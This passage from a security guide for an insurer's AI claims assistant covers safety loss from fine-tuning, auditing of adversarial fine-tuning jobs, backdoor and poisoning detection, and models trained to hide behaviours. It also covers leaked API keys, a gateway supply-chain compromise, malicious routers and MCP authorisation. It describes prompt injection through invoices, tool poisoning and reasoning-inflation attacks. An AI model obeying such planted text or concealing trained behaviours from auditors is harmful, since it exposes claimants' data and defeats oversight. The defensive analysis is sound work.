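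Fraser and colleagues ran similar experiments on two small open models, using versions of the collections with no safety-related questions. They trained each model five times per collection, changing only the random seed, and tested it with 440 unsafe requests. Fine-tuning always made the models more compliant, but by varying amounts. After four passes over Dolly, the Llama model complied with 73% of the unsafe requests under one seed and 82% under another.

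The increase was much smaller when the Llama model trained on its own answers to the same questions. The damage therefore seems to come mainly from content or formats that are new to the model. This matters for the insurer, which chose its letters because the model doesn't already write like that. *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) proposes that harmless training disrupts a part of the model's processing, near the output, that steers harmful requests towards a refusal. On this view, refusals are easy to lose but can be recovered.

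Later studies disagree on how much fine-tuning on harmless data weakens safety. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that training on school maths problems substantially weakened safety in two open models, though less than training on harmful data did. In *Understanding and Preserving Safety in Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026), unsafe answers increased gradually as models trained longer on maths and code. But *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability* (Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues, 2026) found that safety usually fell during the first two passes through the training data and then improved. One Qwen model gave harmful answers to 27% of unsafe requests before training on maths problems and to about 8% afterwards.

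Some of the disagreement probably comes from the tests. Vishnubhotla and colleagues found that a Llama model trained on maths was safer than the original on one set of questions and less safe on another. Two Qwen models trained on multiple-choice or yes/no questions began answering safety questions in those formats, often with a single letter. The automated judge rated many of these meaningless answers unsafe.

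These open models were all small, and those in the studies that compared training runs most closely had at most eight billion parameters. The insurer can't tell from this research whether training on its letters will make a large hosted model more or less safe, so it has to measure the effect.

### Misuse of fine-tuning access

A malicious customer can use the provider's training service to remove a model's safeguards. Filtering the uploaded data catches only some attempts, because examples that look harmless individually can have a harmful effect together. The trained model may also pass standard safety tests because it complies with harmful requests only when they are written in a form the attacker knows.

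Egler, Schulman and Carlini (2025), in *Detecting Adversarial Fine-Tuning with Auditing Agents*, ran eight attack datasets through OpenAI's moderation filter. The filter flagged nothing in most of the datasets. In a dataset where 1% of the examples were adversarial, it flagged some non-adversarial examples but none of the adversarial ones.

An intruder with the insurer's fine-tuning credentials might use its account to remove safeguards that the insurer wants to keep. The insurer's own fine-tuning jobs also have to pass whatever checks the provider uses to stop such attacks. The insurer therefore has an interest in both how many attacks those checks catch and how many harmless jobs they flag.

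### An agent that sees the data and both models

Egler and colleagues used an auditing agent to check fine-tuning jobs. The agent was a language model that could choose which tools to use and in what order. It could read the training examples, get summaries of the whole dataset, and question the models from before and after training. It could also run a standard benchmark of 330 harmful requests, adapt those requests to something suspicious it had found in the data, or write and run Python code. At the end of each audit, the agent gave the fine-tuning job a risk score from 0 to 10.

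The researchers tested the agent on 13 models, from the eight attacks and five harmless jobs, all fine-tuned through OpenAI's interface from GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o or GPT-4.1. The agent, which ran on Claude Sonnet 4, audited each model 20 times with each set of tools. The table shows the share of audits of attack models in which it caught the attack, at three false positive rates.

| Tools available | 0% false positives | 1% false positives | 5% false positives |
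|---|---|---|---|
| Standard benchmark | 0.6% | 19.4% | 29.4% |
| Questions to both models | 0% | 1.4% | 6.9% |
| Training data | 18.1% | 23.1% | 43.1% |
| Training data and questions | 5.6% | 20.3% | 40.4% |
| Training data, questions and adapted benchmark | 45.3% | 47.7% | 57.6% |
| The same, plus summaries | 0% | 4.2% | 59.5% |
| The same, plus summaries and Python | 6.2% | 56.2% | 60.1% |

The data and the models were much more useful together. Reading the data gave the agent an idea of what might be wrong, which it could then test by asking the trained model the right questions. With all its tools, the agent detected each attack in at least some audits.

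At a 1% false positive rate, the best configuration caught 56.2% of the attack audits, or about 90 of 160, and flagged 1 of the 100 harmless audits. With a threshold strict enough to avoid that false alarm, it would have caught only about 10 attack audits. The researchers chose the thresholds using these same audits, so performance on new jobs would probably be worse.

The number of audits makes the evidence look stronger than it is. Auditing one model 20 times shows how consistently the agent judges that model, but shows little about how it would judge a different attack. The 100 audits of harmless jobs cover only five jobs, far less variety than a provider receives. Even if they had covered 100 separate jobs, one false alarm would be compatible with an actual false positive rate of around 5%. Because malicious jobs are probably rare, even a small false positive rate could produce more false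 alarms than real detections.

One harmless dataset, about proteins and disease, often received high risk scores because the agent mistook it for medical misinformation. The insurer's letters about injuries might cause a similar mistake. Some other high scores for harmless jobs were partly justified, because the training had weakened the model's refusals. Egler and colleagues were looking for attackers, so they had to count any of these scores that crossed the threshold as errors, but an insurer deciding whether to release a model would want to know that its refusals had weakened.

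Repeating the audit improved detection. In one test, another agent reviewed ten audits and checked further before giving a final score. When the agents could only inspect the training data and query the models, this raised the detection rate from 5.6% to 49.4% with no false alarms. A single audit with those tools cost about $1, compared with an average of $120 for the training, so a provider could afford several per job. Egler et al. acknowledge that attackers could still evade the detector frequently.

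### Newer audits

No independent replication seems to have appeared yet, but researchers have tested related methods on other models. For *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) built 56 models with hidden behaviours, such as excessive deference to the user, and trained them not to admit to the behaviours when asked. Auditing was harder when the models had learned the behaviour from demonstrations rather than from synthetic documents. Supervised fine-tuning on customer letters also uses demonstrations, so a hidden behaviour in the claims assistant might be one of the harder kinds to find.

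A provider can also check for harmful training by comparing the model's internal numbers before and after fine-tuning. *CANARY* (Parekh, 2026) reports that this method gave perfect detection when only 1% of the training examples were harmful, while tests of the models' written answers detected nothing until the share reached 7.5%. But the 1% result comes from a model with only half a billion parameters. The abstract reports the same result for four model architectures, but the detailed results show weaker detection for one of them even at 5%. The method needs more testing on large models before a provider relies on it.

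*Localize-and-Detect* (Sun, Nita-Rotaru and Oprea, 2026) uses only the models' outputs, which makes its method more practical for a customer. It looks for poisoning that affects a whole task without a trigger phrase. For example, a poisoned claims assistant might recommend the same repairer in every letter about storm damage.

The method first gives the original and fine-tuned models prompts from 141 tasks and selects the three tasks on which their next-token predictions differ most. This step needs the probabilities of only the five most likely tokens at each position. The method then collects 90 answers per task from each model. It ignores words copied from the prompt and raises an alarm if any other word or phrase appears in at least 60% of the fine-tuned model's answers but in none of the original's.

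The method identified the right task in 56 of 108 poisoned models and flagged 1 of 30 clean ones. Many of the attacks it missed had hardly worked. Among the 53 models that produced the planted content in at least 60% of their answers, it identified the right task in 45.

An insurer can often skip the search for the task because it knows what kinds of letters it used. When Sun and colleagues supplied the right task, the second step detected 49 of the 53 successful attacks and raised no false alarms in 430 tests of clean models. However, when they ran it on all 141 tasks, it flagged 21 of the 30 clean models. Someone would have to read the repeated phrases, many of which might be the house style the insurer wanted. The test would also miss a backdoor if its prompts didn't contain the trigger.

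### What the provider and the customer can check

| Check | Provider | Customer |
|---|---|---|
| Misuse in training data | Can scan every job and look for patterns across accounts | Can read its own data and knows what the letters should say |
| Answers before and after training | Yes | Yes, while the original model is available |
| Token probabilities | Yes | Only if the interface returns them |
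| Internal states and weights | Yes | No |
| The real system prompt, tools and claims rules | Only with the customer's help | Yes |
| Keeping a failed model out of use | Can refuse to deploy it | Can refuse to send it requests |

Egler and colleagues list OpenAI's and Microsoft's evaluations of fine-tuned models among existing defences. Passing such an evaluation is useful evidence, but it doesn't show that a model is fit to handle claims, because a model that refuses every request for a weapon might still promise a claimant money.

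The insurer could run its own auditing agent, since it has the letters and can question both models. The insurer would need to rewrite the agent's instructions, because Egler and colleagues' agent judged models against AI companies' safety policies, which don't include the insurer's claims rules. If the agent ran on another company's model, the insurer would also send its letters to that company.

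Neither party can rely on checks at one stage alone. Li and colleagues tested defences before, during and after fine-tuning and found that defences for one stage rarely worked against attacks from another stage.

### A release test for the claims assistant

The insurer should write the test set before training and keep it out of the training data. It might use 500 cases: 200 requests the model should refuse, 100 ordinary claims, 100 harmless requests that sound alarming, and 100 requests that require a tool. The harmless requests are included because fine-tuning can also make a model refuse too much, for example when a burglary victim describes how someone broke a lock.

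General safety questions cover only part of what the insurer needs to know. Vishnubhotla and colleagues suggest adapting them to the format of the model's task. In one test, a claimant might ask for a letter that moves the date of damage into the period of cover. Other tests should ask the assistant to promise a payment or open a stranger's claim, and some should place the request inside an uploaded document.

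The test itself then has four steps.

1. Run all 500 cases on the original model and the tuned one. Use the real system prompt, tool descriptions and settings for both, but connect the tools to a copy of the claims system that contains invented people. Only the weights should differ between the two runs.
2. Repeat every case five times. Fraser and colleagues saw one model refuse a hateful request in one run and comply in another. With two models and five repeats, the test takes 5,000 requests, about a quarter of the assistant's daily traffic, plus any extra calls for tools.
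3. Compare the results case by case. List the refusals that the tuned model lost or added, and check whether it called a different tool or used a different recipient or claim number. An overall score could hide these changes, because losing ten important refusals and gaining ten unnecessary ones would cancel out.
4. Apply thresholds that the insurer set before seeing the results. It might allow no new attempts to open another person's claim, no new promises of payment, and at most two additional failures among the 200 requests to refuse.

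If the tuned model correctly refuses all 200 representative test requests, its true failure rate could still be about 1.5%, since a model with that rate would pass all 200 about 5% of the time. If one in every 1,000 real requests should be refused, the assistant would receive 20 of these a day and could answer one of them about every three days. Repeating the same 200 cases wouldn't reduce this uncertainty much, because it comes from the requests the insurer didn't think to include. The software limits on records and email must therefore stay in place however well the model performs.

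An automated judge can sort the answers, but a person should read every changed tool call and a sample of the rest. The insurer should also ask the provider before sending hundreds of harmful requests, because a warning on its account could interrupt its live service. When Fraser and colleagues tested fine-tuned versions of GPT-4o-mini, OpenAI flagged their account, almost certainly because ten of the benchmark's questions concerned political persuasion.

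If the model fails, the insurer could add examples of correct refusals to the training set and train again. Changing the number of training passes may not help, because the results on this conflict. A provider could also use a training method that protects refusals, but this may reduce accuracy. Vishnubhotla and colleagues tested one such method, SafeLoRA, on a small Llama model trained on science questions. The safest version cut harmful answers from 10.8% to 6.0%, but accuracy fell from 55.4% to 46.3%.

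If the model passes, the insurer should record its exact version, system prompt, settings and test results, and configure the gateway to call only that version, because a general model name might later point to an untested model. Any change to the model or the prompt requires another test. This includes retraining on the same letters, because a different random seed alone can change how often a model refuses.

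The insurer also needs a model it can return to, such as the previous tuned version or the original model with a few sample letters in its prompt. In June 2025, OpenAI's interface kept two earlier checkpoints from each training job as well as the final model. An earlier checkpoint might help if the last training passes weakened the model's refusals, but it wouldn't be a safe replacement if a letter was poisoned, because it learned from the same letters. The insurer should run the release test on the fallback too, and practise switching to it through the gateway while the current model is still working.

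## Protecting API keys, spending limits and gateways

The gateway that sends requests to the approved model also attaches the insurer's API key, which determines what each request may do and who pays for it. The provider doesn't normally check who holds the key, so a thief might be able to run the model at the insurer's expense, start fine-tuning jobs, delete the tuned model or download the 8,000 training letters, depending on the key's rights. The key doesn't give access to claim records, because the connectors use separate access tokens.

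### How keys leak

Many keys leak through web pages. Demir, Vekaria and colleagues (2026), in *Keys on Doormats*, searched the September 2025 landing pages of about 10 million websites for text that looked like an API credential. They tested the credentials for 14 services by sending harmless requests and found that 1,748 worked, including 181 OpenAI keys on 256 sites. The true total is probably higher, because they left out other pages and hundreds of other types of credential.

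A build tool can expose a key by copying it from a developer's configuration file into the compiled JavaScript that every visitor's browser downloads. Of the exposures in JavaScript, 62% appeared only in these compiled files, so a scan of the source code could have missed them. The credentials stayed exposed for 12 months on average. About half disappeared within two weeks after the researchers notified the sites' owners.

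The insurer's web page should therefore send questions to the insurer's own server, which passes them to the gateway, and staff should scan the compiled site before each release. Keys can also leak in other ways:

- **Code repositories.** GitGuardian, which sells software that finds leaked secrets, counted 23.8 million in public GitHub commits during 2024. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (2026) points out that this count doesn't show how many still worked or how many anyone misused.
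- **Logs and error messages.** Before version 1.80.11, the gateway software LiteLLM could include unmasked keys in an error response, according to Snyk's *Information Exposure Affecting litellm package, versions [,1.80.11)* (2026).
- **Build systems.** Software that tests and releases an application often keeps keys in environment variables, which are settings that other programs in the same environment can read.
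- **Compromised machines.** *MalTool* (2026) describes malicious tools for AI agents that search a developer's configuration file for keys.
- **The model's own output.** *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found 572 strings that looked like API keys in public posts by 101 AI agents, though some may not have been real keys. A model can't repeat a key that never enters its context, so the gateway should attach the key outside the prompt.

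### What strangers did with a leaked key

For *Your Agent Is Mine*, Liu, Shou and colleagues (2026) deliberately leaked one of their own OpenAI keys. *Your Agent Has a Middleman You Didn't Vet* (Crosley, 2026) reports that they posted it on Chinese forums and in chat groups popular with people who run routers, which are services that pass requests on to model providers. Strangers used the key to generate 100 million tokens with GPT-5.4. At $20 per million, 100 million output tokens would cost $2,000.

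The traffic included more than seven sessions of Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, and at least one session contained several other credentials. Some of these users may have been customers of a router that had quietly added the leaked key to its supply, but the logs aren't enough to tell, because someone who found the key and used it directly would have left similar records. The experiment shows that people will use a leaked key, but not how often thieves resell one.

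Liu and colleagues also set up decoy relay services with weak security. Other relays began sending traffic through the decoys, which served about 2 billion tokens and exposed 99 credentials across 440 Codex sessions. A badly protected gateway can therefore give strangers free access to a model even if the gateway's owner never leaks a key.

### Controls on the key, in order

1. **Use short-lived credentials where the provider offers them.** With workload identity, the platform that runs the gateway confirms which program is asking, and the provider issues a credential that might expire after an hour. This leaves no permanent key to copy into a repository. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026), from the main index of Python software, recommends short-lived tokens because a thief can use a long-lived one much later. Malware that stays on the gateway could still request new credentials.

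2. **Give each application its own key.** The claims assistant, its test version and the data team's fine-tuning work should each have one. Staff can then revoke a leaked key without stopping the other applications, and the bill shows which key someone misused.

3. **Separate the rights.** The gateway's key needs to run the approved model and nothing else. Rights to read files or start fine-tuning jobs belong on other keys, so that someone who steals the gateway's key can't use it to take the training letters.

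4. **Restrict the network.** If the provider allows it, the insurer should have it accept the key only from the gateway's addresses. A key copied from a laptop would then be useless elsewhere, though an intruder on the gateway could still use it.

5. **Practise rotation and revocation.** To rotate a key, staff create a new one, switch the gateway to it, check that the assistant works, and revoke the old key. After a leak they should revoke first if the assistant can tolerate a short interruption. Deleting the key from a web page or repository isn't enough, because someone may already have copied it.

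Replacing API keys every 90 days would shorten the year-long exposures that Demir and colleagues found, but only if the insurer also fixes the leak. If a build tool put the old key into the website, the next release could publish the new one too.

### What a stolen key costs

Suppose a stolen key allows 2 million output tokens a minute at $20 per million. The thief can spend $40 a minute, or $57,600 a day. If the theft began at 6 p.m. on a Friday and nobody checked the account until 9 a.m. on Monday, the output alone would cost $151,200.

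The claims assistant uses much less. If each of its 20,000 daily requests produced 1,000 output tokens, a normal day's output would cost $400. A daily cap of $1,000 would leave room for busy days and limit how much the thief could spend.

But the thief would reach that cap in about 25 minutes, and the provider would then refuse the assistant's own requests until the cap reset. Someone who wanted to shut the assistant down could do this every day without paying anything. A rate limit would slow the attack. The assistant averages about 14,000 output tokens a minute, so a limit of 100,000 would allow peaks of seven times that while holding total spending to $2 a minute.

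| Limits on the key | Most the thief can spend in a day | Time until the cap stops the assistant |
|---|---|---|
| None beyond 2 million tokens a minute | $57,600 | No cap |
| $1,000 a day | $1,000 | About 25 minutes |
| $1,000 a day and 100,000 tokens a minute | $1,000 | At least 8 hours |

With both limits, a warning at $500 would come after about four hours at the earliest. Staff would have another four hours to revoke the key and switch the gateway to a reserve key with its own cap. Claimants might still have trouble during that time, because the thief's requests would compete with theirs for the 100,000 tokens.

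These limits have to apply at the provider, because a thief who has the provider's key can call the provider directly and bypass any limits in the insurer's gateway. The insurer should also check whether the provider's budget setting stops requests or only sends an email, and how quickly it counts new usage. If the only hard cap covers the whole account, a key leaked from a test system could stop the live assistant, and the reserve key wouldn't help.

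The gateway still needs its own limits, because an attacker can run up costs through the website without a stolen key. A limit on each claimant login would stop one person from using up the day's budget with very long questions.

### Documents that make a model reason for longer

A dishonest repairer can also increase the insurer's API bill by hiding text in an invoice. Reasoning models generate intermediate steps before they answer, and providers generally bill those steps as output tokens. The hidden text can give the model a long, irrelevant problem to work through first. The final answer may still be correct, so the insurer might notice only a delay and a higher bill.

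*OverThink* (2025) reported slowdowns of up to 46 times from this kind of attack. If token use rose by the same factor, a request that normally costs 2 cents would cost 92 cents. About 650 such uploads on top of a normal day's traffic would reach the $1,000 cap. The figure dates from early 2025 and may not apply to current models, so the insurer should measure token use on its own model with a few test documents.

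The simplest protection is to limit the number of output tokens per request, including reasoning tokens. With a limit of 4,000 tokens, the output of a single model call would cost at most 8 cents. In the redesigned assistant, the reader model only extracts four short fields from an invoice, which takes little reasoning, so the insurer can choose a low reasoning setting or a model without reasoning. If the reader reaches its limit, the software should send the document to a claims handler, because an automatic retry would just repeat the cost.

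### What a gateway adds to the risk

With a gateway, the applications don't need the provider's key. Each one uses a credential that works only on the gateway, which chooses a provider account and attaches that account's key. The insurer can revoke an application's access or switch models in one place.

This also gives an attacker one place to steal from. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) explains that a gateway that forwards requests in this way must handle every prompt, answer and tool result in readable form. Encryption protects the connections on either side but doesn't hide anything from the gateway. A break-in at the insurer's gateway could expose claimants' medical details and the keys for every model the company uses. If the gateway keeps logs, they need the same protection as the prompts they contain.

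### The LiteLLM compromise

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway that organisations can run themselves. On 24 March 2026, an attacker uploaded two altered versions, 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, to PyPI. According to LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026), the added code appeared to collect environment variables, cloud credentials, database passwords and keys for logging in to servers. It then encrypted the data and sent it to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. A gateway's environment variables often include the keys for model providers.

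In *Security Townhall Updates*, Dholakia and Jaff (2026) trace the attack to Trivy, a security scanner that ran in LiteLLM's build system. The two executives describe three mistakes. The build system didn't pin Trivy to a specific version, all its steps shared one environment, and that environment contained long-lived credentials for publishing releases. They believe a compromised copy of Trivy gave the attackers those credentials. The attackers then appear to have uploaded their own versions of LiteLLM directly to PyPI. The public source code stayed clean, so a customer who reviewed it would have found nothing wrong.

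LiteLLM says the altered versions were available for about 40 minutes. PyPI reports 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine, and more than 119,000 downloads. One organisation can download a package many times, so this isn't the number of victims. LiteLLM tells anyone who installed the package between 10:39 and 16:00 UTC to check their systems. An affected customer should use this longer window and, as LiteLLM advises, replace every credential on the affected machines.

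LiteLLM's official Docker image, a ready-made package of the gateway and its supporting software, was safe because it used fixed versions. PyPI estimates that 40–50% of LiteLLM installations fetched the newest release. PyPI recommends lock files, which list exact versions and their hashes, and a waiting period, such as three days, before installing anything new. Either a lock file created before the attack or the waiting period would have kept these two versions off the insurer's gateway.

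### Why the gateway still needs updates

In March, LiteLLM recommended version 1.82.6 or earlier as safe, but Dholakia and Jaffer report in *Security Update* that versions 1.81.16 to 1.83.6 contained an SQL injection flaw in the code that checks keys. Someone without a valid key could use it to reach the gateway's database. NixOS, a Linux distribution, published a record warning that the flaw could give access to the credentials the gateway manages. The record links to the US government's catalogue of flaws that attackers have exploited. An insurer that installed 1.82.6 in March and then stopped updating would have avoided the malware but still had this flaw.

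OSV's *CVE-2026-84377* (2026) describes a later flaw that undermined the separation between applications and provider keys. Anyone with a login to the gateway could make it send its provider credentials to an address of their choice. LiteLLM fixed this in versions 1.88.6 and 1.96.2. The public rating is only "medium", which seems low for a company whose gateway holds keys for several providers.

The insurer should keep the three-day wait for routine updates but install urgent security fixes sooner, once someone has checked that the release is genuine. It should also let the gateway connect only to a short list of addresses, such as its providers and its own database. This would have kept the stolen data from getting out in the March attack, and it would prevent anyone from using the later flaw to send keys to an unlisted server. Keeping the gateway off the public internet would make the SQL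 injection flaw much harder for attackers to reach.

### Routers run by strangers

An insurer could avoid this maintenance by using another firm's router, but that firm could then read and change everything that passes through it. Liu and colleagues tested 28 paid routers and 400 free ones. They ran a coding agent through each router in an isolated environment and planted credentials to see whether anyone used them.

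Nine routers, one paid and eight free, inserted malicious code into the tool calls they returned. Seventeen free routers led to the use of a planted AWS credential, and one emptied a planted cryptocurrency wallet. A router that copied data without using it would have gone undetected, so these figures are minimums for the sample.

Two of the nine tried to avoid detection, and a short trial could easily miss both. Crosley reports that one behaved normally for the first 50 requests. The other attacked only agents that ran commands without asking permission, on projects in two particular programming languages.

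Most of the routers came from Chinese-language marketplaces and communities, and the study didn't cover routers sold to large companies under contract. The rates therefore don't apply to an established gateway company. But such a company has the same technical access, so an insurer that hires one needs a contract, evidence of its security practices, and a way to check that it isn't substituting a cheaper model.

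A very low price is also a reason to ask where the access comes from. Hou, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Real-world LLM Service Freeloading*, found 513 open-source projects that turn free chat services and trial offers into APIs, usually against the provider's terms. They did not count stolen keys, because they excluded developer keys and paid subscriptions. They also cite Poison Claude, a service that advertised discounted model access through pooled promotional AWS credits. An insurer that built on such a service could lose access to its model without warning if the provider closed the accounts behind it.

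Liu and colleagues tested a filter that lets an agent download files and install software only from approved sources. In their synthetic tests, it blocked every ordinary attack and 1% of harmless commands, but a simple adaptive attack got past it every time. Liu and colleagues also propose that providers sign their answers so that the customer's software can detect a changed tool call. According to Crosley, they knew of no major provider that did this.

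The claims assistant's email code offers some protection in the meantime. If a router changed the recipient in a tool call, the code would still use the address in the claim record. But neither a signature nor an email restriction would stop the router from copying the claimant's medical report while forwarding it to the model.

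## Granting access to tools and company data

Every tool needs a limit like the one on the claims assistant's email code, which always takes the recipient from the claim record.

### What a tool call carries

A tool call names an operation and its arguments, such as a claim number. Before sending the request to the claims system, the application adds an access token, a string that identifies the calling account and what that account may do.

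The model generates the arguments for each call, so anyone whose text is in the model's input may have influenced them. The model should neither select the token nor receive it as input. When the insurer's developers write the code that attaches the token, they decide whose identity each call carries.

The claims system should authorise the call, because it holds the data and can check the token and the claim number together. A line in the system prompt telling the model to open only the claimant's own claim isn't authorisation. A check in the application is better, but it doesn't help if someone steals the token and calls the claims system directly.

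### The Model Context Protocol

The Model Context Protocol (MCP) is a common standard for connecting models to tools. A tool's owner runs an MCP server, which lists the available operations and carries them out when the application's MCP client calls them. Anthropic's *Bringing MCP 2026-07-28 to Claude* (2026) reports more than 400 million downloads a month of the software kits for building with MCP, four times as many as at the start of the year. Automated systems often download the same kit repeatedly, so the downloads are evidence of wide use but not a count of the companies using MCP.

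The latest revision took effect on 28 July 2026. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) makes authorisation optional, so the insurer can't assume that an MCP server checks who is calling. When a server does follow the rules for web connections, a user's first call goes roughly like this:

1. The client calls the server without a token. The server refuses, and normally names the permission the call needs, such as reading files.
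2. The client sends the user to an authorisation server, the service that issues tokens. The request names the permission and the MCP server that will receive the token.
3. The user approves, and the authorisation server returns a code.
4. If the reply names its issuer, the client checks that this is the authorisation server it meant to use. It then exchanges the code for a token.
5. The client attaches the token to every call, and the MCP server checks that the token was meant for it.

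The last check prevents a thief from using a token stolen from the insurer's document store on the claims system. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization Security Considerations* (2026) notes that this protection depends on the authorisation server supporting it, so the insurer should confirm this for each connector.

The issuer check addresses a weakness that arises when one client uses many servers. Without the check, an attacker who controls one authorisation server could trick the client into sending that server a code that another server issued. The new revision still lets authorisation servers leave out their name, and when they do, the client proceeds without the check.

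If a later call needs more access, the client requests a new token that covers both the old permissions and the new one. This saves the user from approving the same permissions again, but each new token grants more access than the last. An assistant that needed to edit one record in the morning could still have that permission in the afternoon, unless the insurer starts each task with a new token that has minimal permissions.

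The revision also removed sessions from the protocol, so each call is now independent. A server that needs to keep data between calls can give the model a handle, such as a shopping-basket number, which the model passes back as an ordinary argument. The announcement from Model Context Protocol (2026) presents this as an advantage because the model can pass a handle from one tool to another. But text in an invoice could cause the model to pass someone else's handle. The security guide from Model Context Protocol therefore forbids servers from accepting a handle as proof of identity and advises them to tie each handle to the user named in the verified token. The claims system should treat claim numbers the same way.

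These rules establish which program is calling and with what permissions, but not whether the user wanted the call. *Breaking MCP at the Identity Layer*, from SlashID, a company that sells identity security, describes attacks in which every token is valid but the server follows instructions from the wrong person.

### How a claimant can borrow the assistant's access

The claims assistant becomes a confused deputy if its account has more access than the people it serves. Suppose the assistant's account can open all 300,000 of the insurer's claim records. A claimant, whose login shows only his claim, gives the assistant his neighbour's claim number and asks what the plumber found. The model puts that number in a tool call. The call carries a valid token from an account that may open any record, so the claims system returns the neighbour's claim.

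The claimant needed no hidden text or technical skill, and he could have caused the same leak by mistyping his own claim number. Training the model to refuse suspicious requests wouldn't reliably prevent this, since the request looks just like a legitimate one. The claims system has to identify which claimant the assistant is acting for.

MCP's security guide describes another version of the problem that arises at login. Some MCP servers use one fixed ID to connect their users to another company's service. After a user approves that ID, the other company may store the approval in a browser cookie. An attacker can then register an application with the MCP server and send the user a link. If the user clicks it, the other company finds the cookie and skips its approval screen. The attacker's application then receives a code it can exchange for access.

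The MCP server can prevent this by having the user approve each application separately and showing which permissions the application requests and where the server will send the authorization code. The July revision discourages the automatic registration that the attack relies on, but some servers still support it.

### A shared account or the user's permissions

A tool can use one service account for everybody, or it can act with the permissions of the person making the request.

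| | Shared service account | Permissions passed on from the user |
|---|---|---|
| Records that a misled model can open | Everything the account can open | Everything the user can open |
| Name in the claims system's log | The assistant | The user, if the token identifies them |
| Work while nobody is logged in | Easy | Needs a stored credential |
| Setup | One account to create | A reliable way to verify each user and issue tokens |

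If the assistant has only the user's permissions, the claimant can't use it to read the neighbour's record. This restriction helps much less when the user is honest but a document contains malicious instructions. In EchoLeak, the attack worked even though Copilot could read only what the employee could read. An assistant acting for a claims handler who may open 40,000 records could open all of them too.

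To pass on a user's permissions, a server should get a separate token for each service it calls. MCP forbids a server from sending the token it received to another service. The security guide gives several reasons: the other service may log the wrong caller, its rate limits may not work, and someone who breaks into one service could reuse the token in the rest.

Long tasks complicate this. The Agentic AI Foundation notes that agents may work across several systems for extended periods. It says the July revision explains how clients can request refresh tokens for such work. A client uses a refresh token to get new access tokens without asking the user again, so a stolen refresh token is more useful to an attacker than an access token that expires in an hour. The claims assistant doesn't need a refresh token because it answers while the claimant waits.

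Claimants don't have accounts in the insurer's claims system, so the insurer can't pass on their permissions. Instead, its website could check the claimant's login and issue a token that opens one claim for ten minutes. At 20,000 requests a day, an average of about 139 tokens would be valid at once. Someone who stole all of them could open at most 139 claims, compared with 300,000 using the shared account's token. The software that issues the tokens would then be the most valuable target, but it is small, runs no model, and reads no invoices.

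### Tool servers as suppliers

An insurer that connects another firm's tool server relies on that firm much as it relies on the maker of its gateway software. It also lets the firm add text to the model's context, because the model reads each tool's description before choosing one. A description could contain an instruction to include the claimant's medical history in every request "for verification". Security researchers call this tool poisoning. The description may affect how the model uses other tools, even if the model never calls the poisoned one.

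The provider documents that Damianakis and Psounis summarise give high authority to tool descriptions written by the customer's own developers and none to descriptions from MCP servers. A model tends to follow this ranking but is not guaranteed to.

Servers can also label their tools, for instance as read-only. Model Context Protocol (2026) treats these labels as hints that clients should distrust by default, so the insurer's software shouldn't skip an approval just because a tool's maker labelled the tool harmless. Confirmation prompts need similar care because the server supplies their wording. Under the new revision, a server can interrupt a call to request confirmation, for example before deleting three files, but the answer is only as reliable as the server's description of what it will do.

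A tool that was safe when the insurer approved it may change later. MCP servers can notify clients when their list of tools changes, but only clients that have asked for these notices receive them. Model Context Protocol's *Key Changes* (2026) also requires servers to state how long a client may rely on a stored copy of the list. This helps clients keep their copy current but doesn't make anyone review the changes. The insurer should store a hash of each approved tool's name, description and argument format, and have its software block any tool that no longer matches its hash.

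The hash can't detect a change in what a tool does if its description stays the same. A document-search tool, for example, could start copying every query to someone else. If the insurer runs the server itself, it can pin the software version and restrict the server's network access. If the server runs on the supplier's machines, the insurer has to limit the data it sends.

Servers that run on an employee's laptop carry a different risk because they have the same privileges as the application that starts them. According to MCP's security guide, an application that offers one-click installation must show the employee the full command before running it. Few claims handlers could judge such a command, so the insurer should let employees install only servers that its technical staff have approved. These servers should preferably run in a sandbox, which restricts what a program can access.

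### The Salesloft Drift token theft

Drift was an AI chat agent owned by Salesloft, which makes software for sales teams. Businesses connected it to Salesforce, where many companies keep their customer records. In August 2025, attackers stole access and refresh tokens for these connections. Google knew of more than 700 potentially affected organisations, according to The Hacker News (2025).

The tokens let the attackers query customers' Salesforce data directly, so they didn't need to mislead Drift's model. SecurityWeek's *Hundreds of Salesforce Customers Hit by Widespread Data Theft Campaign* (2025) reports that they didn't exploit any flaw in Salesforce's core platform. Between 8 and 18 August they exported large volumes of customer data, including support cases and account records. ThaiCERT's *UNC6395 Targets Salesloft in Drift OAuth Token Theft Campaign* (2025) adds that they were looking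 for keys to other systems, such as AWS, and deleted their query jobs to make detection harder.

Support cases are a good place for attackers to look for keys because customers paste them in when they ask for help. Cloudflare, a network company, searched the data stolen from it and found 104 of its API tokens. It had seen no suspicious use of them but replaced them all, as Decipher's *Cloudflare Details Salesloft Drift Breach* (2025) reports. Cloudflare (2025) learned on 23 August that the breach affected it. Salesloft had already cut the connections between Drift and Salesforce by 20 August, when it issued its alert, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *New Data Theft Campaign Targets Salesforce via Salesloft App*.

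Larsen, Lin and colleagues (2025) published Google's findings in *Widespread Data Theft Targets Salesforce Instances via Salesloft Drift* on 26 August and updated them two days later, because the attackers had also stolen tokens for other Drift connections. They advised customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as potentially compromised. CRN's *Cloudflare Says Customer Support Data Impacted In Salesloft Drift Breach* reports that the attackers had used stolen tokens on 9 August to read email in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. A customer that replaced only its Salesforce token on 26 August would have left its other Drift tokens in place.

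The insurer should therefore keep a list of every token each supplier holds, what each token gives access to, and who can revoke it. When a supplier reports a breach, staff should revoke all of that supplier's tokens before investigating. Cloudflare also introduced new rules for replacing the credentials of outside integrations.

A cap on the number of records opened per hour would slow a theft but might not stop it. If each request opens one claim, the assistant opens about 833 claims an hour on average. A cap of 2,500 an hour would still let a thief export all 300,000 records in five days, and the Drift attackers had about ten days. A token that opens only one claim would have made a bulk export impossible. If a supplier can't work with such tokens, the insurer can give it a separate copy of the data with only the fields it needs.

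### Two exits through approved services

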